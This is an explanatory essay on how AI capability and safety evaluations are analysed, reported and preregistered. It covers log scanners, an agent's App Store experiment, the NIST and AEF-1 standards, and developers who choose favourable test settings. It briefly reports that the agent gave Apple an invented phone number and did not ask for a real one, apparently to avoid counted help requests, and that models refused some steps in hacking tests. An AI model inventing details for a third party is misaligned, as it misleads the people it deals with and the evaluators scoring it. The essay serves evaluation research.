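Nobody can read every transcript of a large evaluation, so *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) describes a partly automated method. Staff of UK AISI, the US government's AI testing centre and several research organisations wrote the paper together. The method's steps are to define the purpose, organise the logs, read some of them, narrow the question, build a scanner (a program or language model that searches logs for a pattern), validate it and use the results.

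In an example from Dubois and colleagues, models had done unexpectedly badly on a set of hacking challenges. The researchers read some failed attempts and found that models had refused steps they called too dangerous, or had stopped halfway. A search for words such as "sorry" found a few of these cases but missed refusals in other wording. The researchers then had a language model sort each transcript into one of four categories, from no refusal to complete refusal. It matched the human label in 99% of 400 samples, though a single researcher supplied those labels. Scanners for subtler behaviour may do much worse, because a refusal is easier to recognise than an attempt to deceive. Dubois and colleagues call for rigorous comparisons of methods, since much of what evaluators know comes from informal experience.

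Using a language model to read logs brings back the problem of unreliable graders. Kirgis and colleagues reply that looking for one behaviour in a transcript is much easier than completing the task. They also argue that money is better spent on reading a few logs closely than on extra runs. They want evaluators to agree on compatible log formats soon but keep using different analysis tools, so that the field doesn't settle too early on an inferior one.

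### Evaluations in the real world

Better log analysis can't make an artificial task realistic. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues, 2026) proposes supplementing benchmarks with a few long tasks, usually in real settings. People may help the agent past obstacles unrelated to the ability under test, such as CAPTCHAs, the puzzles websites use to keep out bots. Researchers then study the logs closely rather than relying on a single score.

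In the first experiment, an agent running on Claude Opus 4.6 had to write a simple iPhone app and get it published in Apple's App Store. The experiment was mainly about the paperwork. The agent took about 45 minutes to build a breathing-exercise app, publish a privacy policy, fill in Apple's forms and submit everything, which cost $25. Apple approved the app ten days later, and in the meantime the agent spent about $975 checking whether a decision had come.

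People intervened five times. Apple's rules or a software crash made four interventions necessary, and the agent caused the fifth by losing track of some login details. The logs also showed that the agent had given Apple an invented phone number instead of asking for a real one. The researchers had told the agent that they were evaluating it and would count avoidable requests for help, which may have encouraged it to invent the number.

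One success is good evidence that the task is possible but not that the agent is reliable, because even an agent that succeeds only 5% of the time will sometimes succeed on its first try. This uncertainty may not matter much for an early warning, because a spammer can submit many apps and ignore the rejections. Kapoor and colleagues told Apple about the result four weeks before making it public.

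Evaluations like the App Store test can't cleanly rank models, since two runs of the same agent may differ more than two agents do. Other teams can't repeat them exactly, because websites change and the answers may appear online. A standards body therefore couldn't use the test to compare this year's models with next year's, but it could use it to check whether its benchmarks have missed an important ability.

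Kapoor and colleagues surveyed earlier evaluations of this kind and found that almost all lacked a clear definition of what they measured, a record of human help, public logs or a joint account of cost and ability. They recommend supplying all four, doing trial runs and monitoring the agent as it runs. Most of these recommendations concern what evaluators disclose, so teams can follow them for any task.

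### Standardising the report instead of the test

If two laboratories only have to describe their harnesses instead of sharing one, a reader can see that the conditions differed but can't correct the scores for the difference. Several bodies have still preferred to leave the choice of test method open. In an outline for a general standard on AI testing, NIST planned to avoid prescribing methods because they were still changing so much. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of developers, asked in *FMF Comments on NIST Outline of Draft TEVV Standard* (2025) for an appendix on advanced general-purpose models, which need some practices that are less relevant to narrow systems.

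NIST's TEVV-Athlon draft of August 2026 lets tests differ even more. (TEVV stands for test, evaluation, verification and validation.) Each organisation combines its own "Events" and "Tools" to produce data on "Blocks", which relate to the concepts it wants to measure. A hospital considering an AI note-taker, for example, might combine a test on recorded consultations with a trial on one ward. The result would suit that hospital's decision, but if a second hospital assessed another product differently, the two results wouldn't show which product was better. The draft includes one assessment, which NIST constructed as an illustration, so it doesn't yet show that organisations can build good ones themselves.

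Reporting rules must be specific to be useful. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, published by Canada's innovation ministry (ISED), asks evaluators to explain why they developed a test, which risks it covers and which contexts the results apply to. It also asks them to explain their margins of error. SecureBio reports that a pre-release version of GPT-5.5 scored 52.0%, plus or minus 0.3%, on 322 questions about practical virology. A margin that narrow probably covers only differences between repeated runs. If the questions are a sample of those an expert might have asked, the standard error is about 2.8 points.

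### AEF-1 and the four days with Astra

A report should also describe the conditions under which outsiders tested the model. The AI Evaluator Forum, an industry group, covers these conditions in a voluntary standard called AEF-1. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* describes the standard as a set of "minimum operating conditions", with questions about how an evaluation took place and about conflicts of interest.

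SecureBio helped write AEF-1 and explains how it follows the standard. SecureBio asks for a model close to the version the public will get, and for another without safety filters or safety training. It never accepts funding that depends on its results. Developers can ask it to remove confidential business information from a public report, but not unfavourable findings. It tells readers whether any removal materially affects the conclusions.

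SecureBio's disclosure for GPT-6 Astra shows how such a standard can help readers interpret an evaluation. According to NPR, OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio five business days with the model before its release, but SecureBio got four. Under AEF-1, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. SecureBio reduced the scope of its assessment. Readers now know to be cautious about drawing conclusions from what it didn't find, which a list of scores wouldn't have shown them.

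The disclosure did not get SecureBio more time. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research told NPR that outside evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice before a release. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, thinks the notice is short because developers have all the bargaining power. An evaluator could refuse to work with less than 20 days, but the developer might then choose a less demanding evaluator or release the model without an outside test. Kokotajlo wants the law to require outside evaluations and to specify how extensive they must be.

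### Claims that nobody outside can repeat

Some tests are too dangerous to publish, which makes safety claims based on them hard to check. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) suggests requiring papers at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, to list every claim that an advanced model is safe enough, along with the claim's scope and the material needed to check it.

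The strength of a claim would depend on how much its authors share. If they publish the prompts, code and scoring rules, they can make the claim in full. If publication would be dangerous, they can show the material to a confidential panel and make a qualified claim. If they can't share it even in confidence, they may mention the result as background, but not use it to argue that a model is below a danger threshold. Reviewers could challenge the chosen level of disclosure, so that authors don't call material secret merely to avoid scrutiny.

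This gives developers a reason to grant outsiders access, because they wouldn't be allowed to state a strong conclusion without it. The main weakness is that developers publish many of their most important safety claims in system cards on their own websites, which a conference can't reject. A regulator could apply the same three levels to those claims. Repeating a test would still not show that it measures the right thing, so the list of claims would work best alongside Barnett and Thiergart's list of assumptions.

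### Preregistration and its limits

The main objection to flexible rules is that developers will choose favourable settings. Suppose a model's true level on the hacking test is 52, just above the alarm at 50, and the rules allow two prompts, two token limits and two ways of scoring, for eight combinations in all. If their scores vary independently around 52 with a standard deviation of 3 points, a combination picked in advance will score below the alarm about 25% of the time. If the developer tries all eight and reports the lowest score, it will be below the alarm about 90% of the time. Real combinations share tasks, so their scores would tend to move together and the second figure would be lower in practice, but developers would still have an incentive to report the lowest score.

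The usual answer is preregistration, which here means fixing the tasks, settings, number of attempts, scoring rule and threshold in a dated plan. Medical researchers have used it for years. In 2015 Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin compared large US government-funded trials of treatments for heart disease. Of 30 trials published before 2000, 17 reported a significant benefit on their main outcome. After researchers had to register that outcome in advance, 2 of 25 trials reported one. Other changes over the same period may explain part of the fall. In AI safety evaluation, preregistration exists mostly as proposals such as PREP-Eval, and nobody seems to have measured its effect.

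A plan is also of little use unless somebody compares it with the results. Ben Goldacre and colleagues checked 67 trials in five leading medical journals and found that 58 failed to report outcomes as planned or added new ones without saying so.

AI developers can get around the rule more easily than medical researchers can. A drug trial takes years and involves hospitals, but a developer can privately test a model in a weekend, find the settings that give a low score and then register those. An outside evaluator with hidden tasks can prevent this if it registers the plan before it gets access to the model. The rules also need a minimum standard of elicitation, because even a developer acting in good faith could register a weak prompt and a small token limit, follow the plan exactly and understate what the model can do.

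An evaluator can't anticipate every problem when writing a plan. Researchers found the faults in τ-Bench only when they read the transcripts, and following a strict plan would have kept all 25 faulty tasks in the score. But an evaluator who removes tasks after seeing the results could choose the removals that give a favourable score. To prevent this, the evaluator can specify in the plan how reviewers will identify faulty tasks, and have them decide without knowing which model attempted a task or whether it passed. The evaluator then publishes the score both with and without the removed tasks.

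METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol came close to this arrangement because it gave the model's time horizon under METR's existing rule for handling cheating and under two other rules.
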